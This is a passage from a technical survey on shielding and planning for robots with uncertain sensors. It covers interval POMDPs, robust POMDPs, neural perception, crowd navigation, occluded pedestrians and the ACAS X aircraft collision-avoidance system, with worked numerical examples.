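The first problem is too little data. Suppose the sensor missed the hazard in 2 of 20 tests in hazardous corridors. The estimated miss rate is 0.1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012 to 0.317. After one "clear" reading, the hazard probability could then range from 0.0015 to 0.038, even if the designer knows the false-alarm rate exactly.

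Conditions can also change after deployment. If dust on the lens raises the miss rate to 0.3, a robot that crosses after one "clear" reading has a mission risk of 0.03 instead of 0.01. The increase would not appear in data collected with a clean lens.

Finally, errors can repeat from one reading to the next. A second "clear" reading lowers the hazard probability from 0.0122 to 0.0014 only if the errors in the two readings are independent. If the second reading repeats the first one's error, perhaps because a shadow hides the spill both times, the probability stays at 0.0122. A robot that assumes independence then underestimates its risk about ninefold. Tests of single readings cannot detect this problem, because the error rate per reading is still 10%.

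### From labelled data to intervals

Scarbro and Mangal designed their shield for the first problem. It suits a robot that has known dynamics and perceives its state through a neural network, such as an aircraft that estimates its position on the runway from camera images. The designer runs the network on images labelled with the true state and counts how often each state s produces each output o. From these counts, the designer calculates an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for each probability Z(o | s). A POMDP with such intervals in place of exact observation probabilities is called an interval POMDP.

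The intervals handle rare errors better than plain estimates do. If an output never occurs in 100 images of a state, the plain estimate is zero, and a robot that sees this output would rule out the state. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.036, so the state remains possible.

The safety guarantee requires every interval to be correct. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances. The taxiing problem has 16 states and 16 outputs, so it has 256 intervals. To guarantee 95% confidence overall with this bound, each interval can have only about a 0.0002 chance of being wrong. The experiments use a significance level of 0.05. If that level applies to each interval, as the description suggests, the sum is far above 1 and the overall confidence could be zero.

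The intervals also rely on the labelled images being independent. A thousand consecutive video frames from ten test drives may contain little more information than ten images, and the intervals would then be much too narrow.

### Tracking a set of beliefs

The designer also needs an ordinary shield for a robot that knows its state. This shield lists, for each state, the actions that keep the robot inside a safe set C with probability at least γ.

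During operation, the robot cannot observe its state directly, and it cannot compute its exact belief because the belief depends on the uncertain error rates. The shield therefore tracks a set of beliefs, described by a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. The probability Z(o | s) of output o in state s is known only to lie in an interval, so after each action and output, the shield applies Bayes' rule to every belief in the set with every allowed value of Z(o | s). The lowest and highest resulting probabilities of each state become its new bounds.

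Linear programs can find these bounds quickly, but Bayes' rule is nonlinear because it multiplies two uncertain quantities, the predicted probability of a state and Z(o | s), and then divides by the total. Scarbro and Mangal replace the product with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies, and remove the division by rescaling the variables. The new set contains every belief the robot could have and some it could not. Tracking the exact set would be impractical because its number of corners can grow exponentially with time.

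The shield permits an action only if, under every belief in the set, the states in which the ordinary shield allows that action have a total probability of at least a threshold β.

A worked example has two states, and the robot's action changes nothing. The probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot receives an output that state 1 produces with probability 0.7 to 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.2 to 0.4. The lowest new probability of state 1 combines the lowest old one with the least favourable output probabilities:

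0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538.

The highest is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871.

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold β is 0.6. The shield blocks the action because 0.538 is below β. A robot that used the midpoint of every interval would calculate a probability of 0.727 and take the action.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that the true error rates lie in their intervals. Under that assumption, whenever the new shield permits an action, the ordinary shield would allow it in the robot's true state with probability at least β. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the new shield will permit any action, and the robot is stuck if the shield blocks them all.

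The second theorem covers a whole mission of H steps. Let λ be the confidence that all the intervals are right. If the robot starts in C and always takes a permitted action, then with probability at least λ over the choice of training data, it stays in C throughout with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

This resembles the calculation for a decision limit in the section on kinds of guarantee, with a risk of 1 − βγ per step, and the guarantee weakens just as quickly. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is 0.358. Raising that probability to 0.95 with the same γ and number of steps would require a β of at least 0.9974, but the highest value tested was 0.95.

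Both theorems also assume that the error rates during operation match those that produced the data, and that errors at different steps are independent given the true states. For example, if the robot's second look always repeats the first look's error, the probability of a second miss after a first is 1, far outside any interval centred on 0.1.

### Five shields on four problems

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields:

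- "Latest reading" uses only the most recent output and forgets everything earlier.
- "Single belief" tracks one belief, calculated from plain estimates of the error rates.
- "Sampled beliefs" tracks up to 500 beliefs, calculated from error rates drawn at random from the intervals. It can miss the worst belief, so the theorems do not cover it.
- "Full set" is the method with linear programs.
- "Belief support" is the earlier shield by Carr and colleagues, which ignores probabilities.

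In TaxiNet, an aircraft has to stay aligned with the runway. Obstacle is a grid world with 50 states but only three outputs. CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a cart, has 82 states and 82 outputs. Refuel is a grid world with 344 states and 29 outputs, in which the robot cannot directly observe whether it has crashed or run out of fuel. A learned controller proposed the actions, and when the shield blocked one, the robot took a random permitted action instead. The table gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. Each threshold-based shield uses the threshold, out of nine, that led to the fewest failures.

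| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Full set | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Belief support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |

The full set reduced failures compared with a single belief, but partly by stopping the robot. On Obstacle, 28% of the runs that did not get stuck ended in failure with the full set, compared with 34% with a single belief. On TaxiNet, the figures were 32% and 42%. When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose the thresholds that maximized the number of runs completed safely, the single belief did better. The robot completed 63% of TaxiNet runs safely with it, compared with 53% with the full set.

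On CartPole, the outputs nearly identify the state, so the choice of shield hardly mattered. On Refuel, the simplest shield, "latest reading", was the most useful. With a low threshold, 97% of its runs finished safely and 3% failed.

A second set of tests used error rates chosen from the intervals to cause as many failures as possible. On TaxiNet, the full set failed in 27% of runs and the single belief in 37.5%. But the search for bad error rates was weak, since it scored each candidate on only five runs. On Obstacle, the single belief even failed less often with these rates (12%) than with random ones (16%).

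In another TaxiNet test with various interval widths, the advantage of the full set nearly disappeared. Its best result was 27% failures with 19.5% of runs stuck, while the single belief reached 29.5% failures with only 0.5% stuck.

Using the full set is also much slower. On TaxiNet, one decision took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 21 for sampled beliefs and 0.0094 for a single belief. On Refuel, the full set was impractical, and sampled beliefs took 384 milliseconds.

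### When conditions change

A sensor's overall accuracy can change simply because the robot goes to different places. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time near the centre of a runway and 70% near the edge. If 95% of the test images come from near the centre, its measured accuracy is 97.6%. On an aircraft that spends half its time near the edge, its accuracy is 84.5%. Conformal prediction calibrates on overall error rates, so it can lose its guarantee when the robot's mix of locations changes. Scarbro and Mangal avoid the problem by estimating a separate error rate for each state, which does not depend on how often the robot visits it.

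They also compared their shields with a conformal prediction shield in a simulated version of TaxiNet without such a change. At its strictest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the full set failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At its loosest setting, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs.

A change in the error rates themselves is harder to handle. Scarbro and Mangal's intervals allow only for chance variation in the data, although they present them as protection against this too. If the sensor at the fork misses 200 hazards in 2,000 looks, the interval runs from about 0.087 to 0.114. The dusty lens has a miss rate of 0.3, which is well outside that interval, and more data from a clean lens would only make the interval narrower.

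In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how much observation probabilities can change before a given policy loses too much expected reward. The designer sets the largest acceptable loss, and the algorithm finds the largest δ for which the loss stays within that limit even if every observation probability shifts by up to δ. Increasing δ cannot reduce the worst-case loss, so the algorithm can search by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

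The tolerance depends strongly on the task. In the tiger problem, a shift of 0.015, such as a sensor being right 83.5% of the time instead of 85%, can reduce the expected reward by a quarter. In a rocksample problem with three rocks, the same relative loss requires a shift of 0.71.

How much sensor error a robot can tolerate also depends on its policy. If the robot at the fork crosses after one "clear" reading, its mission risk is 0.1m, where m is the miss rate, so it stays within a risk limit of 0.02 as long as m is at most 0.2. If it requires two "clear" readings, its risk is 0.1m², and it can tolerate a miss rate of up to 0.447. Kraske and colleagues found a similar difference in a factory example with two inspection policies, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for a machine that is 90% accurate. Each policy let through about one faulty part in 100 with its own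 machine, but the one designed for the less accurate machine tolerated a much larger loss of accuracy.

The analysis has two versions. In the first, the shifted sensor has fixed error rates. In the second, its error rates may depend on everything that has happened so far, which allows a wider range of harmful shifts. For a small rover problem in which the expected reward may fall by 10%, the tolerance was 0.108 in the first version and 0.101 in the second. The second version is nevertheless easier to compute, and took about half an hour on a rocksample problem with 16,385 states. Neither version covers readings that are impossible under the original model.

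### Errors that repeat

The history-dependent version can represent repeated errors, but only with a very large δ. At the fork, the second look's miss rate would have to rise from 0.1 to 1, a shift of 0.9. Few useful policies would still meet the constraints under a shift that large, so modeling the repetition directly is better.

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, explain why successive camera images can be correlated. The images are independent only if we know both the object and everything else that affects them, such as lighting and clutter. A robot that stands still in an unchanging scene learns almost nothing new after a handful of images.

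Partial repetition already removes much of the benefit of a second look. Suppose the second reading at the fork copies the first with probability one half and is otherwise independent. After two "clear" readings, the hazard probability is

0.01 × 0.55 / (0.01 × 0.55 + 0.81 × 0.95) = 0.0071,

about five times the 0.0014 that the robot would calculate if it assumed independence.

A designer can add the cause to the POMDP's state, as with the smeared lens in the first section, but cannot list every shadow and reflection. Velez and colleagues instead learn how strongly readings from different viewpoints are correlated. Their robot then weighs the information from a new viewpoint against the driving needed to reach it. This improved detection over the alternatives they tested, both in simulations and in trials with a real robot that looked for doors and signs. But the sensor model changes with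 every reading, so a standard POMDP planner would have to build and solve a new problem each time.

A designer can easily measure how often errors repeat by recording pairs of looks. If each look has a 10% chance of error and errors are independent, the second look should be wrong in 10% of the pairs in which the first was wrong. This test needs more data than a test of single looks, because only the pairs with a wrong first look, about one in ten, are informative.

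### Planning for the worst model in a set

Unlike a shield, which only blocks actions, a robust POMDP accounts for model uncertainty when choosing a policy. The designer specifies a set of possible transition and observation probabilities, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over that set.

The worst case depends on whether the sensor model stays fixed between looks. Suppose the miss rate at the fork is between 0.05 and 0.2. If it is a fixed value m, a hazardous corridor produces a "clear" reading and then a "hazard" reading with probability m(1 − m), which is at most 0.16. If the rate may change between looks, the probability can reach 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Allowing for change is safer if conditions vary, but otherwise it makes the robot more cautious than necessary.

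Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study temporal-logic requirements when the probabilities can change at each step. They treat the uncertainty as an opponent that chooses the probabilities after each of the robot's actions. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a two-player game with limited information, so known results about such games also apply to it. The equivalence holds provided that the set of possible probabilities for each state and action has finitely many corners and the opponent can choose from each set independently.

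If the opponent sees the true state, uncertain probabilities leave the almost-sure, limit-sure and threshold problems in the same complexity classes as for ordinary POMDPs. If the opponent also has only partial information, it is unknown whether any algorithm can decide almost-sure reachability or recurrence.

Practical algorithms restrict the robot to a finite-state controller and alternate between improving it and finding the model that is worst for it. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, train a neural network on the current worst model, extract a finite-state controller from it, and calculate the controller's worst-case cost exactly. That value is a guaranteed upper limit on the controller's cost under every model in the set, although training is not guaranteed to find a good controller.

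In Galesloot and colleagues' aircraft problem, the probabilities that the pilot responds and that an intruder changes course could each be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Their method's median worst-case cost over 20 training runs was 103.3, against 116.0 for an earlier solver. No policy could get below 94.2. The earlier solver did better on a problem in which one robot has to intercept another. Galesloot and colleagues suggest this is because their training method undervalues gathering information. The guarantee limits only the average cost over runs.

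Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, assume that the worst model is fixed from the start but that the robot doesn't know which model it faces. In their example, a robot has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It can sense only whether the obstacle is in its current row, and wind sometimes blows the robot south. A controller optimised for any one place hit the obstacle at least once, on average, when the obstacle was in one of the others. The robust controller needed only two memory states to get past the obstacle, and its chance of a collision was at most 2% in all three cases.

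The algorithm uses formal verification to find the model on which the controller performs worst, adjusts the controller to do better on that model, and repeats. It keeps the best controller found so far, since improving performance on one model can worsen it on another. It can handle sets of more than 100,000 models by exploiting what they have in common.

### Neural perception inside the model

Counting a network's outputs, as Scarbro and Mangal do, discards the confidence that the network attaches to each answer. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, put this confidence directly into the belief update. If the classifier assigns probability f(s | z) to state s when it sees image z, the new belief is proportional to

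f(s′ | z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

The classifier replaces the observation function Z, which nobody could write down for every possible image. Schäfers and colleagues prove that the update is exact if the classifier's probabilities are exact and the image depends only on the part of the state that the classifier predicts.

The formula also treats all states as equally likely before the classifier sees the image, which matters when the training images are unbalanced. Suppose 10% of the photographs used to train a classifier at the fork show hazards. After a "clear" image, it correctly reports a hazard probability of 0.0122. But the robot's belief already includes the 10% prior probability of a hazard, so the update counts it twice and gives 0.0014 after a single look. With equal numbers of clear and hazardous photographs, the classifier would report 0.1 and the update would give the correct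 0.0122.

In one test, a robot moved through a grid where each cell showed photographs of a different kind of flower, and it had to avoid the poisonous ones. With a standard point-based solver, the method's average return was 56.6. The same solver averaged 57.8 when given the true content of each image and 24.3 when it ignored the images. It averaged 45.1 when its belief came only from the classification of the latest image, so combining the images over time helped.

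Schäfers and colleagues also added noise to the images and tested whether the robot should ignore uncertain classifications. Ignoring them helped in a traffic-light problem when many images were noisy, but it worsened results with the flowers, probably because an uncertain classification still narrowed down the possibilities. The traffic-light classifier was also often confident but wrong on noisy images, and checking its uncertainty cannot catch such errors. The robot drew a new image at each step, so the tests do not show what happens when a car repeatedly observes the same snow-covered light. If the classifier makes the same confident mistake each time, the update counts each one as new evidence, and the belief soon puts nearly all its probability on the wrong state.

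*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) includes the neural network in the model. The network divides a continuous environment into finitely many regions and gives the same output everywhere within a region. A robot that stays in one region of an unchanging environment therefore gets the same output every time, and in the model, as in reality, the repeated readings add no information. This requires the state to determine the network's input, which is realistic for a few distance measurements but much harder for a camera image that also depends on weather, shadows and dirt on the lens.

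## What caution costs in task performance

A designer who doubts a sensor's error rates can plan for the worst of them, but the robot will then look more often, take more detours and sometimes stop. The safety requirement makes part of this loss in performance unavoidable. The rest comes from conservatism, which means ruling out behaviour that would have met the required level of safety.

### Measuring the loss

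Researchers use several measures, and each can mislead on its own:

- Lost return is the drop in average reward. On the largest rock-collecting problem, for example, a shield roughly halved POMCP's return.
- Longer travel time is easy to interpret, as when the trip through the densest pedestrian crowds nearly doubled in length. But an average over completed trips leaves out the robots that never arrived.
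- The share of actions blocked shows how often a shield intervenes. Blocking an action that the planner would never choose costs nothing, whereas blocking one move through a doorway can cost the whole task.
- The share of runs that never finish reveals robots that are safe but useless. The particle-based safety filter kept a robot safe near an antenna, but by itself it let the robot reach the goal in only 5% of runs.
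- The unused risk allowance is the permitted risk minus the actual risk. With a limit of 0.05, a robot at the fork that always looks once runs a risk of 0.01 and leaves 0.04 unused. This is a loss only if a riskier plan would have been cheaper.

The performance a planner loses through excess caution is fairly measured against the best policy that meets the same requirement with the same sensors. Most experiments compare with an unconstrained planner instead, so the loss they report also includes whatever performance even the best policy must give up to meet the requirement.

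### Where the loss comes from

The corridor example can separate the sources of lost performance. Crossing costs 2, each look costs 1, and the safe detour costs 10. As before, the robot crosses only after a fixed number of "clear" readings and takes the detour after any "hazard" reading.

| Situation | Cheapest plan | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can see whether the corridor is clear | Cross if it is clear | 2.80 |
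| Noisy sensor, mission risk of at most 0.01 | Look once | 4.44 |
| The same, but the miss rate may be as high as 0.317 | Look three times | 7.30 |
| Noisy sensor, no risk allowed | Take the detour | 10.00 |

The increase from 2.80 to 4.44 comes from real uncertainty about the state. A better sensor can remove much of that increase. If each look were right 99% of the time, the average cost of looking once would be 3.86, and the risk would fall to 0.001.

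The cost rises to 7.30 because the robot's miss rate is uncertain. The plan assumes a rate of 0.317, the upper end of the interval from 20 tests with two misses. At that rate, two "clear" readings would leave a risk of 0.01005, just over the limit, so the robot needs a third. If the true miss rate is 0.1, every look after the first is unnecessary. After 2,000 tests with the same share of misses, the upper end would be 0.114, two looks would be enough, and the cost would fall to 5.98. More tests with that share of misses would never justify a single look, because one look only just meets the limit at a miss rate of 0.1 and the upper end would always be higher than that.

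The detour results from a strict specification, which only the person who sets the limit can relax, however much data or computation the robot has. The specification is too strict only if the operator would have accepted a small risk.

Approximation in the algorithm can add a loss in any of these situations, and better computation can remove it. The plans in the table are an example. After one "hazard" reading, the hazard probability is only 0.5, so half of these detours are unnecessary. If the robot instead keeps looking until it has one more "clear" reading than "hazard" readings, or two more "hazard" readings than "clear" ones, its average cost is 4.09 and its risk is 0.011. With a risk limit of 0.011, a planner that considered only the plans in the table would have an average cost per mission 0.35 higher than this.

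### When gathering information pays

Each look takes time and leads to a needless detour on some missions, so a further look is worthwhile only if it reduces risk enough. The last column below divides each plan's increase in cost by its reduction in risk, both relative to the row above.

| Plan | Average cost | Risk | Extra cost per unit of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 2.00 | 0.1 | – |
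| Look once | 4.44 | 0.01 | 27 |
| Look twice | 5.98 | 0.001 | 171 |
| Look three times | 7.30 | 0.0001 | 1,467 |
| Take the detour | 10.00 | 0 | 27,000 |

If the designer can assign a penalty to harm, the column shows when looking is worthwhile. The first look is worthwhile when the penalty is above 27, as in the multiplier example, and the second when it is above 171. If four or five looks are also available, looking remains worthwhile up to a penalty of about 455,000, above which the detour is better.

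Looking helps most when the penalty for harm is 80. Without a sensor, crossing and taking the detour would then both cost 10, including the expected harm, while a robot that looks once has an average cost of 5.24. Looking is less useful when one option is already clearly better. If the detour cost only 3, looking once would cost 3.18 on average, so the robot should take the detour without looking.

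If the second reading always copied the first, the second look would add 0.82 to the average cost and remove no risk.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Excessive caution can leave a robot standing still in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a scene is complicated enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

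Growing uncertainty seems to explain this. If the radius of the region where each person might be grows by half a metre per second, the regions around two people three metres apart meet after three seconds, and before long they cover the floor. Many researchers therefore tried to predict individual people more precisely.

Trautman and Krause argued that better individual predictions do not solve the problem. Suppose people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, with gaps narrower than the robot. A planner that predicts each person separately finds no way through, even if it knows exactly where each of them would walk if the robot weren't there. Real people would each move over a little, but the planner's model leaves out this cooperation, so neither better sensors nor a longer search would help.

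*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) presents a model that predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. The model starts from individual predictions and gives more weight to combinations of paths in which everyone keeps apart. The robot then follows its part of the joint prediction. An extended version allows for several possible destinations per person.

Trautman tested these planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended planner and twice as often as the basic one. At densities of nearly one person per square metre, the extended planner performed about as well as people who steered the robot remotely. A planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

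In this test, then, extra caution did not improve safety. One reason is that evasive routes can be dangerous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way. The test took place in a single room, where overhead cameras tracked the diners, so it provides little evidence about robots that have to find people with their own sensors.

Later papers also find that cooperation is needed, but they describe other causes of freezing and other remedies. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a crowd can also hide the landmarks a robot uses to find its position, so the robot may have to choose its direction, and where to point its camera, partly to see them again. *DenseCAvoid* (2020) trains a navigation policy on predicted pedestrian movements and reports up to 48% less freezing. *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians who are likely to box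 the robot in and steers it early around the area where that could happen. According to the paper, above a certain density a robot can hardly avoid all freezing unless people cooperate.

Relying on cooperation also creates risk. If one person in 50 fails to make way and the robot depends on someone making way 20 times per trip, it will meet at least one person who doesn't on a third of its trips. The robot still needs to be able to stop in time.

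Stopping is usually a reasonable fallback for a slow, light robot, because people can see it and walk round it. Stopping is less safe in a doorway or at the end of an escalator, where people behind may keep pushing forward. A planner that relies on stopping should therefore avoid places where the robot must not stop.

### Driving past a blocked view

When a parked van could be hiding a pedestrian, one approach is to assume that someone is there. The planner places imaginary "phantom" road users in the hidden area, computes everywhere they could go, and keeps the car clear of all those places. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this ensures safety but overestimates the risk and slows the car.

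A short calculation shows how much. Let d be the distance to the nearest point where a hidden pedestrian could step into the car's path. To stop in time, a car with speed v, reaction time τ and braking deceleration a needs

vτ + v² / (2a) ≤ d.

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car may drive at up to 32 km/h if d is 10 metres, 20 km/h if d is 5 metres, and 6 km/h if d is 1 metre. At 6 km/h, it would take about a minute to pass a 100-metre row of parked vans, compared with 9 seconds at 40 km/h.

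A POMDP planner can reduce this loss by weighing how likely a hidden pedestrian is and by anticipating that the car will see more as it moves. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) explains that POMDP planners for blocked views model the car's future ability to sense and react. The car can edge forward because it can still brake if someone appears. It can also move sideways to see further round the obstruction, although the 2025 paper on contingency planning criticizes this because expert drivers usually keep to their intended path.

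The benefit depends on how the planner approximates the POMDP. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) uses QMDP, which computes each action's value as if the car would see everything from the next step on, and averages these values over the belief. QMDP therefore treats waiting behind a van and edging forward as equally informative, although only edging forward improves the view, so a car that relies on it may wait too long.

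The study compares this planner with a simpler rule that slows the car near blocked areas and with an "oracle" baseline. In one simulation, the car followed a plan that looked safe at each moment but brought it too close to the blocking vehicle to steer around it. The paper describes the car's behavior as too conservative.

A collision in January 2026 raised the opposite concern, too little caution. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a record from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board struck a child who ran into a Santa Monica street from behind a double-parked SUV. The company said the child had minor injuries. The collision happened at drop-off time within two blocks of an elementary school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether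 the car had been cautious enough in these circumstances.

McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) gives the impact speed as less than six miles an hour. If the car was braking at 7 m/s² at that moment, it needed only about half a metre more to stop. A slightly lower approach speed might have prevented the collision, though the record does not establish what speed would have been appropriate.

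In a POMDP, the belief would account for the circumstances that NHTSA lists. The SUV blocks the same view at any hour, but a child is much more likely to be behind it at school drop-off time than at midnight. A planner with one fixed probability for hidden pedestrians would be too slow at midnight, too fast near a school in the morning, or both.

Stopping is a weaker fallback for a car than for a robot in a dining hall. According to the 2021 paper on active perception, ensuring only that the car is at rest before any collision is a weak guarantee, because others may still hit it. A car that stops halfway into a junction to get a better view may be in more danger than one that stays behind the line or clears the junction. The planner has to choose a safe place to stop before the car starts edging forward.

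### Collision warnings between aircraft

An airliner cannot stop in the air, and an unnecessary manoeuvre can bring it into conflict with a third aircraft. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system with hand-written rules that warns pilots of nearby traffic and can instruct them to climb, descend or level off. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations, over 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no collision risk.

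Its planned successor, ACAS X, derives its advice from a probabilistic model. In an earlier study in the same line of work, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, treated the problem as fully observable when sensors locate the other aircraft precisely and as a POMDP when they do not. ACAS X divides the work into two stages:

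1. Before the flight, an optimiser considers up to 10 million states of an encounter. It assigns a large cost to a near mid-air collision, a small cost to an alert, and further costs to reversing or strengthening earlier advice. It works backwards from the time of a possible collision and stores the score of every action in a table. This takes about 10 minutes.
2. In flight, the system updates its belief about both aircraft every second and uses that belief to look up the scores and choose an action.

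This is much like the QMDP approximation in the crosswalk study, because the table assumes a known state and uncertainty is considered only at the lookup. This assumption is less of a problem here, since climbing or descending has little effect on how well the sensors can track the other aircraft.

The optimised system can also delay an alert. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, waiting may show whether it will pass above or below. An immediate alert might be unnecessary, or it might send the pilot the wrong way and have to be reversed. Waiting helps because new information arrives whatever the pilot does.

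In simulations, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and the number of alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues also give the safety improvement as 54%, but this appears to be the share of the risk that remained. Because both risk and alerts fell, many of TCAS's alerts must have come from limitations in its rules that better computation could remove.

ACAS X did worse during approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS. It was too cautious there because the optimisation model did not include these approaches, in which aircraft deliberately fly close together.

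In studies cited by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), ACAS Xa, a later version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS. These tests may have used different encounters from those behind the 2012 figures, so the difference in results does not by itself show that the designers gave up safety for fewer alerts. No airline had ACAS Xa in operation when the NTSB published its report in 2026.

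### Checking the table against proofs

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked whether the table's advice prevents near collisions, which they define as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each type of advice, they calculated the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will stay clear, and used a theorem prover to prove these "safe regions" correct.

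Suppose two aircraft approach each other in level flight at the same altitude, and one pilot receives an alert to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model allows 5 seconds for the pilot to react. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach that climb rate and another 2.4 seconds to gain the rest of the height it needs. An alert less than 10.6 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally is therefore too late to guarantee separation.

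Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with all 648.6 billion points in the table, assuming a pilot delay of 3 seconds. At 97.7% of the points, either the advice was safe or no safe advice was available. A safer alternative existed at the remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion points. These percentages do not describe actual flights, because the table has more points in dangerous areas and many of the encounters are rare.

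In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing while another, 1,200 feet above it, is descending. They would have crossed safely, but the system alerts the first pilot not to climb, which leads to a near collision about 20 seconds later. The cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers began to improve.

The check is conservative because it rejects advice that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it for ever, even if ACAS X would correct it in time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extends the proofs to advice that a later instruction can make safe.

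In other respects, the check is too optimistic. Both studies by Jeannin and colleagues assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. The 2015 study also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, which removes the partial observability that the belief is meant to handle. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) let the other aircraft manoeuvre independently and proved that the first aircraft can still avoid a near collision from suitable starting positions if the other's acceleration stays within a known limit.

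### When the fallback is silence

TCAS withholds manoeuvre instructions from descending aircraft less than 900 feet above the ground, because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger alerts in landing aircraft. The NTSB notes that newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody adjusted the threshold.

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington collided with an Army helicopter. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, gave the crew a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision. As designed, it gave no instruction to climb or descend, because the airliner was below the altitude threshold for such instructions. When investigators simulated another collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, with a threshold of 300 feet, the risk of a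 near collision fell by more than 90%.

Lower thresholds could bring back some of the needless alerts. In a NASA study by Rorie and Sadler (2026), all 12 pilots wanted to change the thresholds, as long as this did not significantly increase needless alerts near the ground.
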